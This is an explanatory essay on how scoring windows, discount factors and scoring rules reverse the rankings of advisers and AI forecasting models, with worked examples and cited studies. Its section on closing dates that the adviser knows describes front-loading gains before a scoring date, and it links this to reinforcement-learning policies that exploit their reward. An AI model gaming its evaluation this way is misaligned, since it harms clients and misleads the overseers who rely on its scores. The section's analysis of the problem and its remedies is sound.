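# How the choice of scoring window decides which AI advisors look competent

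## How a score depends on when the outcome is measured

People often choose advisers by their results, but results take time to arrive, so the scorer has to pick a date on which to measure them. The adviser can be a fund manager, a tutor, a forecasting model or an AI agent that runs a business. The scorer can be a client deciding whom to hire, a laboratory that compares models, or a training algorithm that adjusts a model towards whatever scored well last time. The *scoring window* is the time between the advice or action and the measurement date. A *rank reversal* occurs when two advisers swap places because the scorer applies a different measurement date to the same record.

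Models can swap ranks very often as the scoring window grows. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models simulated accounts in live cryptocurrency and US share markets for about 30 days in April and May 2026, and ranked them by cumulative return as the window grew. In each of four set-ups, one model overtook another between 19 and 29 times, although five models make only ten pairs. A client who hired the leader on day 10 could easily have ended up with a different model from a client who did so on day 25.

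### Two advisers over twelve months

Markets are noisy, so this first example leaves out luck. Adviser A's advice gains 9 in the first month and loses 1 in each later month, for a total of 10 − T after T months. Adviser B's advice loses 4 in the first month and gains 1.5 in each later month, for a total of 1.5T − 5.5.

| Months scored | A's total | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −4 | A |
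| 3 | 7 | −1 | A |
| 6 | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | B |
| 12 | −2 | 12.5 | B |

The two lines meet at T = 6.2. Neither adviser changes between month 6 and month 7, but a client who reviews advisers every six months keeps A, while one who reviews them once a year keeps B. The six-month client sees totals of 4 and 3.5, which look like a near tie, and ignores the monthly figures they already have, which show that A has lost money five months in a row.

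The right scoring window depends on when the client needs the money, so a longer one is not always better. A client who needs it in month 3 should hire A. A score can mislead when the scorer measures the outcome on a different date from the one that matters to the client and nobody notices.

### Three other spans of time

Three other quantities have names similar to "scoring window". The first, the *forecast horizon*, is the time between making a forecast and the date the forecast is about. A January forecast of December's inflation rate, for example, has a horizon of eleven months. The scorer of a single forecast has to wait at least that long, so the horizon is easy to confuse with the scoring window. The difference becomes clear when a forecaster has made many forecasts. A scorer who stops after one year can count only the forecasts that have come due by then, so a five-year forecast adds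 nothing to the score.

The *optimisation horizon* is how far into the future training counts an action's consequences. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the usual target is the sum of present and future rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which training counts only the reward for the next action, so the optimisation horizon is a single step. The paper points out that such an agent can still show longer-term behaviour, much as language models that learned to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time can write coherent paragraphs. A scorer can still judge that agent after a day or after a year.

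The "time horizon" of an AI agent is the most misleading of the three names. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

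Here t is the time a person takes, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Later models have such long time horizons that they are hard to measure with METR's tasks. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

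h rates a task's difficulty in units of human labour, though many readers take it for the time an agent can work alone. One of the original paper's main authors corrects this reading in a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), and METR adds that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR scores the finished run, so even its longest tasks have practically no scoring window after the work is done. If an agent spent twenty minutes on a job that takes a programmer two hours, and the code broke in the eighth month, the score would not reflect the failure.

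### Discounting as a soft window

A scorer can gradually reduce the weight of later results instead of cutting them off at a single date. To do this, the scorer uses a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period that passes before it arrives. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a gain counts for 90% of its size if it arrives after one month and 81% after two. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the fixed window as a special case of discounting in which the weights drop to zero after step m.

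The choice of discount factor can decide the ranking even when the scorer sets no closing date. If both advisers run forever and each month is weighted γ times as much as the month before, the weights after the first month add up to γ/(1 − γ). A's discounted total is then 9 − γ/(1 − γ), and B's is −4 + 1.5γ/(1 − γ). B ranks first when 2.5γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 13, which requires γ to be above about 0.84. At 0.8 the totals are 5 for A and 2 for B. At 0.9 they are 0 for A and 9.5 for B.

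The 6.2 in that fraction is the month where the lines crossed. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) restates a textbook identity that explains why. If a process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, its expected undiscounted total up to the random end equals the discounted total of the same process run forever. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) months on average, which is 6.2 at the critical factor. A's and B's totals are straight lines in T, so averaging them over uncertain end dates gives the same result as reading them at the average end date. If the totals were curved, the two results would match only roughly.

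The length of a soft window depends on how it is defined. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* counts the steps until half the weight is used up, which is about 13.5 for a discount factor of 0.95, and gives 10 to 20 steps as the limit of planning at that factor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* counts the steps that hold all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5%, the same discount factor gives 59 steps. A reader who sees an "effective horizon" without its definition can therefore misjudge it by a factor of about four.

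### When the choice of window makes no difference

For fixed windows, if two advisers' running totals cross when plotted against time, some closing dates favour one adviser and some favour the other. If one adviser's total is never below the other's, no closing date can put the second adviser ahead.

Foster and Mitra (2003), in *Ranking investment projects*, carry the condition over to discounting. They number the periods from 0 to n, write A₀, A₁, … Aₙ for the running totals and x for the discount factor, and rearrange the discounted total as

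A₀(1 − x) + A₁(x − x²) + … + Aₙ₋₁(xⁿ⁻¹ − xⁿ) + Aₙxⁿ

Because the weights are positive and add up to one, a discounted total is a weighted average of the running totals at every possible closing date. A project therefore wins at every discount factor if its running total is never lower than the other project's and is higher at least once. Their example compares yearly returns of (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) with (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). The second project earns more in three of the five years, but its running totals are −6, −3, 1, 7 and 9, against −2, 0, 3, 7 and 10 for the first. It never gets ahead, so the first project wins at every discount factor.

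The converse does not hold. If two projects' running totals cross, their ranking must differ between some fixed windows, but it need not differ between discount factors. Foster and Mitra compare a project that costs $10 million and returns $5 million and then $8 million with one that costs $12 million and returns $10 million and then $3 million. The running totals cross twice, with the second project ahead after one year (−2 against −5) and behind after two (1 against 3). A scorer with a one-year window therefore prefers the second project. But the first has the higher present value at every constant discount rate, because the difference between them, 2 − 5x + 5x², is positive for every discount factor x.

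Foster and Mitra found that if the discount rate can vary from period to period, the running-total condition becomes necessary as well as sufficient for suitable patterns of rates. This makes sense because a rate that stays near zero until some date and is enormous afterwards is almost a fixed window. Economists call this kind of comparison time dominance. Dietz and Matei (2013), in *Spaces for agreement*, combine it with a similar treatment of risk for public projects such as climate policy. People are unlikely ever to agree on one discount rate for such projects, but they might agree on a choice that comes out ahead under a whole class of rates. The method leaves some pairs unranked, including advisers A and B.

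Plotting the running totals is an easy first step before debating which window to use. In practice, though, the curves stop at today's date. Anyone who plotted A and B in month 6 would have seen A ahead the whole time.

### What a longer wait costs

Long windows have drawbacks that discourage scorers from using them. Over ten years a scorer can collect 120 separate one-month results but only two separate five-year results, which are too few to be strong evidence of skill. Outside events, such as a recession, a new competitor, or a client's decision to stop following the advice in year three, also have more time to affect each long result. And a developer who waited five years to find out which of two AI models gave better advice would be learning about models long out of service. Delay also makes training harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue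 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the point that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, for instance in choosing a new research direction.

Short windows avoid most of this, but they leave out whatever happens after they close. The shortest window gives the *immediate rating*, a user's judgement of advice before learning how it turned out. The *hindsight rating* is the same user's judgement after learning the outcome.

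Online businesses regularly face this problem. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) describes a firm that wants to know whether a new feature keeps customers for years. Its randomised trial often ends too soon to show this, so the firm relies on something it can measure early. An early measurement used in place of a later outcome is called a *surrogate outcome*. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a short-run effect as the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. The simplest surrogate it describes uses the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric.

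The two advisers' first-month results are 9 for A and −4 for B, so no positive conversion factor can put B ahead. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives the assumption that fails here, which is called surrogacy. It requires that, once the scorer knows the early measurement, knowing which treatment a person received adds nothing about the long-term outcome. With A and B, knowing which adviser the client hired matters most. The same paper notes that many treatments continue to have effects after the short window because they are still being given, as when a client keeps an adviser. A scorer can instead add a *closing value*, an estimate at the end of the window of the later gains and losses that the adviser leaves behind, but the scorer then faces the same difficulty in making that estimate.

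Another option is to score how an adviser works instead of its results. One reason to do so comes from *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, which says that pass-or-fail scores become less informative as tasks get longer and as agents find more ways to satisfy a check superficially. Zhao and colleagues graded their trading agents on criteria such as whether they chose relevant tools and obeyed trading rules. The resulting rankings reversed 0, 5, 8 and 2 times in the four set-ups, far less often than the rankings by return. But in the tool-use set-up, Grok-4.20 made the highest return with the lowest tool score. A measure can produce a steady ranking even if it has little to do with results, so steadiness alone is weak evidence that the measure picks good advisers.

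### Closing dates that the adviser knows

A and B had no choice about their paths, but an adviser who can choose and who knows the closing date may *front-load*, arranging for visible gains to fall inside the scoring window and costs to fall after it. Suppose the client stops scoring at month 12, and the adviser can take a deal that gains 3 in month 1 and costs 5 in month 13. The client loses 2, but the adviser's score rises by 3. It would rise just as much if the later cost were 50. Discounting weakens the temptation without removing it. At a monthly factor of 0.9, the cost of 5 counts as about 1.4, so the deal still looks good, while the cost of 50 counts as about 14, so the deal looks very bad.

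Some advisers would do this on purpose, but the same pattern can appear when nobody intends it. A firm might have a hundred advisers, half with A's habits and half with B's. It ranks them at month 6, dismisses the lower half and has its recruits copy the survivors. A's type scores 4 and B's type 3.5, so only A's type remains after one round, even if none of the advisers knew there was a scoring date.

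Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when the reward differs from what the designer wants, the policies with the highest return will tend to depart from the designer's wishes, and more so as the learning improves. They also allow that a model with a developer-instilled "character" may instead exploit its reward in ways that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

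The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the closing date deprives a deliberate front-loader of information it needs, but it doesn't help with the firm above, which dismisses people at month 6 whether or not they know the date. Drawing the date at random would affect both. A scorer can try to tell the causes apart by announcing a new date. A deliberate front-loader should move the bad results of its advice to just after that date, while an adviser acting from ingrained habit should keep to the old timing. This test is less clear-cut for AI systems, because a model that saw many announced dates in training may have learned to respond to them without any real intention.

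### Scores for probabilities

Gains and losses can measure an adviser who acts, but a forecaster who states probabilities needs a different kind of score, and a poorly chosen one rewards exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true beliefs. The best-known is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.30. If the gap were not squared, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so the unsquared gap is not a proper scoring rule.

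For a quantity such as a temperature or a price, the forecaster can give a probability for every possible range. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, sums the Brier scores for the claim that the outcome will be no higher than a threshold, over every possible threshold. A lower score is again better. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

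Neither formula contains a date, so the scorer decides how far ahead the questions resolve. A proper rule only ensures that, on each question the scorer counts, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster can have the best average Brier score on questions about next week and the worst on questions about next year, and an average over both will mostly reflect whichever kind is more numerous.

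## Forecasting models that win at short range and lose at long range

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 28 language models on simulated worlds. The more capable models were more accurate over the shortest forecast horizon and less accurate over the longest.

### Forecasts about a simulated world

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid the long wait for distant outcomes by asking about a computer game. In Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, rival civilisations found cities, collect gold, discover technologies and fight wars. Computer players play a game, and the researchers take a snapshot at turn 60. The forecaster gets a report of about 300 lines, with each civilisation's gold, territory, population and other quantities every five turns, and a log of events. It then predicts later turns, and the researchers score the predictions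 against the rest of the game.

The benchmark has seven horizons, H1 to H7, from 30 to 210 turns after the snapshot. Some questions have yes-or-no answers. Others ask for a quantity, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240, and for these the forecaster gives five quantiles (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90). A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below, so a forecaster who gives a p90 of 30 cities thinks there is a 90% chance of fewer than 30. The CRPS is calculated from all five quantiles.

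Distant turns are much harder to forecast. Averaged over nine models, forecast error (CRPS) was 4.8 times as high at H7 as at H1. The same models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, which shows that they could read the report.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard AI benchmarks. They used a rank correlation to compare the models' order on that index with their order by CRPS. The correlation is +1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 at H1 and −0.42 at H7.

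The H7 correlation is less certain than its 95% interval of −0.72 to −0.02 suggests. The researchers resampled the models but kept the questions fixed, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of models. Lee and colleagues drew the questions from only 11 worlds, and another 11 might have given a different number. Near-duplicates among the 28 models are less of a concern, because the correlation strengthened to −0.68 when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't cover models released after May 2026.

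The reversal also depends on which quantity is being forecast. Gold, territory, population and the number of cities can all collapse, and treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the worlds. A civilisation's technology count cannot fall, and its overall score is protected from long declines. At H7, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that can collapse and positive for the other two. Only the gold correlation (−0.46) was clearly different from zero on its own.

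### Why following a trend pays and then stops paying

One sample report covers a civilisation called Komi, which had 50 gold at turn 1, 113 at turn 30 and 261 at turn 60. Its treasury was more than doubling every 30 turns. If a forecaster assumed it would keep gaining 148 gold every 30 turns, as it did in the latest interval, the forecast would be about 400 gold at turn 90 and 1,300 at turn 270. Extending the growth rate instead would give about 600 and 90,000. For comparison, Lee and colleagues use 2,000 gold as the full range of treasury values when they scale their scores.

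Suppose each forecaster uses its projection as its p90. The pinball loss is the part of the CRPS that comes from a single quantile. For a p90, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below.

| | Straight-line p90 | Loss | Accelerating p90 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 90, growth continues to 600 gold | 400 | 180 | 600 | 0 |
| Turn 270, a war has cut the treasury to 300 gold | 1,300 | 100 | 90,000 | 8,970 |

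Extending the acceleration wins at turn 90 and loses badly at turn 270, though the forecaster did the same thing both times.

A high p90 can be reasonable. Raising it from 1,300 to 90,000 adds 8,870 to the forecast's penalty if the treasury ends below 1,300 and reduces the penalty by 79,830 if the treasury reaches 90,000. If those are the only two possibilities, the higher figure is better whenever the boom has more than a 10% chance of lasting. Many trends have that much chance of lasting 30 turns, but far fewer have it over 210.

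The results by quantile fit this account. On the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and p90 accuracy fell from +0.78 at H1 to −0.57 at H7, while the correlation for the p10 stayed flat. The more capable models raised their upper quantile to follow the growth and left the lower one where it was. Their ranges were wider than those of weaker models, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense of giving too narrow a range.

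### Separating the growth from the crash

Strategy games are complicated, so Merrill and colleagues also built a simpler test. They generated 50 artificial epidemics from the SIR model, a standard set of equations for how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. They gave each forecasting model 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and had it forecast up to 210 days ahead. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30 to 70%.

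The more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62, and this held at every horizon, the shortest of which was 30 days. The test therefore shows that they forecast worse when a growth trend breaks, but it doesn't show them switching from winning at short range to losing at long range.

For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in a similar way. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. An appendix describes this result as null, but under either description more capable models did not do worse. They also did better when the drop was permanent, with a correlation of +0.70. A crash alone therefore does not cause the reversal. The researchers did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, so they have not shown directly that the break is necessary, though the Komi arithmetic suggests it is.

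Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways at once, including size, age and training. To separate the effects of size and training, Merrill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At 16 days ahead, post-training never increased the forecast error on an epidemic tenfold. At 210 days, it did so on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On straight-line series, post-training never caused a tenfold increase at 210 days for either model.

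At 210 days, the larger post-trained model had an average error (CRPS) of about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme tenth from each end, although the simulated populations never exceeded one million people. Anyone who knew what the numbers counted would have rejected such forecasts, which is one reason to be careful about applying this result to models in ordinary use.

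### Thirty-five years of measles

Every simulated epidemic slowed down, and any forecaster who follows trends will look bad on series chosen because the trend ended. The same objection applies to three of the study's real datasets, which the researchers chose knowing that growth had not lasted: COVID-19 cases in 60 countries (a correlation of −0.54), house prices in 19 American cities from the end of 2005 (−0.67 at 36 months) and 12 episodes of hyperinflation (−0.59).

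Measles is a fairer test because Merrill and colleagues included mild seasons as well as severe ones. They used every American state and season with good enough records from 1928 to 1962, just before the vaccine, for a total of 1,339 state-seasons. The models received 12 weeks of case counts from the late-summer low and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The correlation between model capability and accuracy was +0.64 at two weeks, had turned negative by eight weeks, and was −0.42 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20.

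The long-range figures depend on a few models. Three Mistral models from 2024 forecast measles well despite modest capability scores. Without them, the 16-week correlation shrinks to about −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

The explanation for measles is also less settled than the one for the simulated worlds. The researchers attribute the measles result to ordinary seasons, in which cases stayed low and a high p90 overshot. But 90% of outcomes should fall below an accurate p90, and at 16 weeks only 21% did on average, so most seasons ended above the typical model's p90. The abler models came closer to 90%, which means they were right more often about how high cases might go, but their average scores were still worse.

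A few extreme overestimates would explain this. Several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 16 weeks, compared with roughly 400 for the Mistral models, and averages that high almost certainly come from a small number of forecasts. If so, a client who asked a more capable model for one measles forecast would usually have received a good one, but occasionally a wildly wrong one. The median over the seasons might have ranked the models quite differently from the mean.

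### Where the reversal fades

Influenza shows no reversal. On modern American surveillance data the correlation was +0.14, indistinguishable from zero. It was +0.22 on historical epidemics, but that test included only seven models, too few to learn much from. Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues had specified that the effect requires accelerating growth that may break. They think flu grows too gently to trigger it, since even the most explosive historical epidemics produced a median overshoot of only about threefold.

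Telling the models what the numbers represent often helps, and people who ask for forecasts normally do this. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, which restores the usual order. Some of this change may come from memory, because most models on the panel have the course of the pandemic in their training data. In a cleaner comparison using measles, the researchers added one sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. Among the 23 models with enough usable answers, the 20-week correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08.

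Naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. Yet when the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each economy, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

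Extended reasoning doesn't seem to help much at long range either. Merrill and colleagues used it when they reran three of the most capable models on part of the measles data, and the models' errors at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed.

### The same forecasts under a different score

On the yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, the more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether the type of question explained this, Merrill and colleagues reused the quantile forecasts. They used each forecast to calculate the probability that the outcome would exceed the median outcome for that question, then computed a Brier score for that probability. On the four quantities that can collapse, the same forecasts had a correlation with capability of +0.50 when scored by Brier score and −0.51 when scored by CRPS.

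In the Komi example, a forecaster with a p90 of 1,300 gold and one with a p90 of 90,000 could give nearly the same probability that the treasury will exceed 500, and neither can lose more than 1 point on that question. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. At each threshold between 1,300 and 90,000, the second forecaster gives at least a 10% chance that the treasury will be higher. If the treasury ends at 300, each of those 88,700 thresholds adds at least 0.1² = 0.01 to the second forecaster's score, for a total of at least 887.

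The measles results were similar. The researchers tested nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and the more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Their CRPS was presumably worse because of thresholds higher than almost any real season reached.

Which score is better depends on the client, as does the right scoring window. If a hospital orders beds in proportion to the p90, it pays for every unit of overshoot. But if it just has to decide whether to open one extra ward, only a single threshold matters, and the more capable model may well be the better choice at 20 weeks too.

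The reversal appears only at long horizons and only with a score that measures how far off a forecast is. It does not show up in the CRPS at H1, or in a Brier score at a single threshold at H7. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score such as the CRPS alongside yes-or-no results, which most forecasting benchmarks for language models do not do.

### Stock prices over days and over months

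Forecasters can also change rank without runaway growth. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to look up prices, indicators and news about large American companies and then forecast each share's return. A forecast scores zero if its direction is wrong and up to 100 if its direction is right, depending on how close its size is to the real move. If a share rises 5%, a forecast of a 3% rise scores about 75.

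| | 1–10 trading days (232 tasks) | 21–126 trading days (164 tasks) | All 396 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 56.4 | 52.3 | 54.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 |

The trained model forecasts better than GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, over days but worse over months. It ranks first overall partly because 59% of the tasks are short-range. If fewer than about 40% had been short-range, GLM-5.3 would have ranked first with the same forecasts.

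This comparison deserves only limited weight. Guo and colleagues give no margin of error for the split by horizon and do not explain why the order changes. They also kept only tasks where the evidence available on the day supported the share's later movement, which makes the market look more predictable than it is. On all 412 candidate tasks from the last four months of the test, the trained model scored 35.2, a simple momentum rule scored 28.3, and GLM-5.3 scored 19.3.

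GLM-5.3 may also have been trained on some of the answers, since it came out on 14 August 2026, after all the short-range outcomes and many of the long-range ones were known. Its score on the selected tasks fell to 28.1 in the last test period, while the momentum rule stayed near 42 throughout, as one would expect if GLM-5.3 had memorized earlier prices. But memorization does not obviously explain why GLM-5.3 did relatively better at long range, because the short-range outcomes were known first.

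### Company accounts over five years

The evidence from company accounts is much larger. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 78 items in the accounts of American companies, such as revenue and debt, from one to 20 quarters ahead. The paper compares Forma, a small neural network built for this task, with other models on forecasts made from 2010 to 2024. The other models include a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a chain of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones.

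The score is the share of variation in companies' changes that a forecast explains, relative to predicting the average change for every company. Higher is better. Some rivals don't cover every item and company, so each is compared with Forma only on the cases both can forecast.

| Cases compared | Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 20 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | Random forest | 39.8% | 19.3% |
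| | Forma | 39.0% | 22.5% |
| Items the chained trees cover | Chained boosted trees | 32.6% | 13.3% |
| | Forma | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Language-model sample | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.5% | 7.8% |
| | Forma | 38.0% | 23.7% |

Both tree-based models lead by less than one percentage point one quarter ahead, but Johnson and colleagues had enough forecasts to rule out chance for both. The chained trees lose their lead by the second quarter and the random forest by the third. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of three language models, never leads and falls further behind as the horizon grows.

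The researchers attribute the pattern to how accounts drift back to normal after an unusual quarter. A simple formula with one rate of drift per item and horizon explains 18.3% of the variation over all horizons, while Forma explains 28.9%. The researchers credit the difference to Forma better capturing how the speed of the drift depends on the company's other accounts. Accounts have little time to drift in a single quarter, so it makes sense that the models perform similarly at that range.

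An analyst forecasting next quarter's earnings can use the random forest. Someone valuing a whole company should prefer Forma, because most of a company's value usually comes from cash it will earn more than a year from now. The long-range scores mostly leave out companies that fail, because a forecast for year five is scored only if the company still files accounts then.

The scoring rule also matters. The table uses squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. On average absolute error, where lower is better, the three language models score 0.362 to 0.368, close to the 0.348 of a version of Forma trained for that measure.

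Language models also do worse at longer range on other kinds of data. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a simple baseline that repeats the last seasonal cycle. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15% lower than the baseline's at short horizons, but 7% higher at medium horizons and 5% higher at long ones. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 3% lower at short horizons, 33% higher at medium and 21% higher at long. Specialised forecasting models beat the baseline at every horizon, even though the benchmark deliberately kept only series that they found difficult, and they would probably do better on ordinary data.

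### The shrinking period for backtests

Most developers test new models with *backtests*, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. A backtest is fair only if the model has not seen the outcomes, so the events must fall between the end of the model's training data and the day of the test.

The time between a model's training cutoff and its replacement is getting shorter. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) say this is because developers now train on data from closer to the release date and replace models sooner. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindcast* that a question about the future for last year's models can be covered by the training data of this year's.

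Shortening the period between the end of a model's training data and its test limits long-range forecasts the most. If the training data end in January and a developer tests the model in July, the developer can score 26 consecutive one-week forecasts but only one six-month forecast and no one-year forecasts. Paleka and colleagues warn that this pushes tests towards short horizons, where success may not carry over to longer ones. A shorter period also leaves fewer questions, which makes the scores noisier. In the simulated worlds and the measles data, a developer who could test only the shortest horizons would have seen the more capable models ahead, with no sign that the ranking reversed at longer ones.

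Developers cannot safely lengthen the scoring window by telling a model to ignore what it has learned. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on past share prices, economic figures and interest-rate decisions. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier, the share of the time it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but it chose the right answer almost as often as before.

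A developer's stated training cutoff is not a reliable guide to how recent a model's information is. Llama 3.3 70B's answers fell to chance level after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to have information about a meeting held after its stated cutoff. Scoring only events after a model's release is safest, but it shortens the scoring window further.

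Simulated worlds avoid the problem, because no training data can contain a game that nobody has played yet. They also let developers score a 210-turn forecast on the day it is made. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting people, who adapt. Developers who want to test on real events can use long-range questions that happen to resolve early, though these are rarely typical of the rest.

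## Long-range predictions judged on the questions that resolve first

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for another seven decades, so people deciding which long-range forecasters to trust have to judge them on the questions that have already resolved, which are an unusual sample.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in one of these subjects or superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. The institute had therefore chosen the superforecasters based on a short scoring window. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined a group of their own type,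 and finally debated with a group of the other type before forecasting again.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of debate barely changed either side's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

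AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
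| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, these figures give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The near tie overall therefore depends partly on which subjects happened to have questions due by 2025, because more AI questions would probably have put the experts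 ahead, and more climate questions the superforecasters.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about the risks by 2100, and found that every correlation was close to zero. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of the rest of the century, but since their estimates resemble everyone else's, giving them more weight would hardly change the average. The test could also miss a real relationship, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which pulls correlations towards zero. The score also combines all the subjects, so someone with unusual foresight about AI alone might not stand out.

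### Why early answers are mostly yes

A question such as "Will this happen by 2032?" can resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but it normally resolves no only when the deadline arrives. Suppose there are 100 separate events, each with a 10% chance of happening in any year until it does. The chance that a given event happens within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One forecaster correctly says 65% for every event, and another says 95%. A scorer who counts only resolved questions would typically see this:

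| Scored after | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier score of "65%" | Brier score of "95%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |
| 9 years | 61 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.0025 |
| 10 years | 65 | 35 | 0.2275 | 0.3175 |

The overconfident forecaster leads for nine years and loses on the last day, when the 35 events that never happened are scored. Gathering more results before the last day doesn't help, because all 61 of them are events that happened, so a forecaster who gave every event a 100% chance would have a perfect score until then.

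A scorer can avoid this by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known, but that means waiting ten years. It is quicker to ask for a probability for each year and score every event, whether or not it has happened. If the second forecaster thinks the yearly chance is constant, 95% over ten years implies about 26% in the first year. Ten of the 100 events happen in that year, so the better forecaster, who said 10%, is ahead after one year, with a Brier score of 0.09 against about 0.115.

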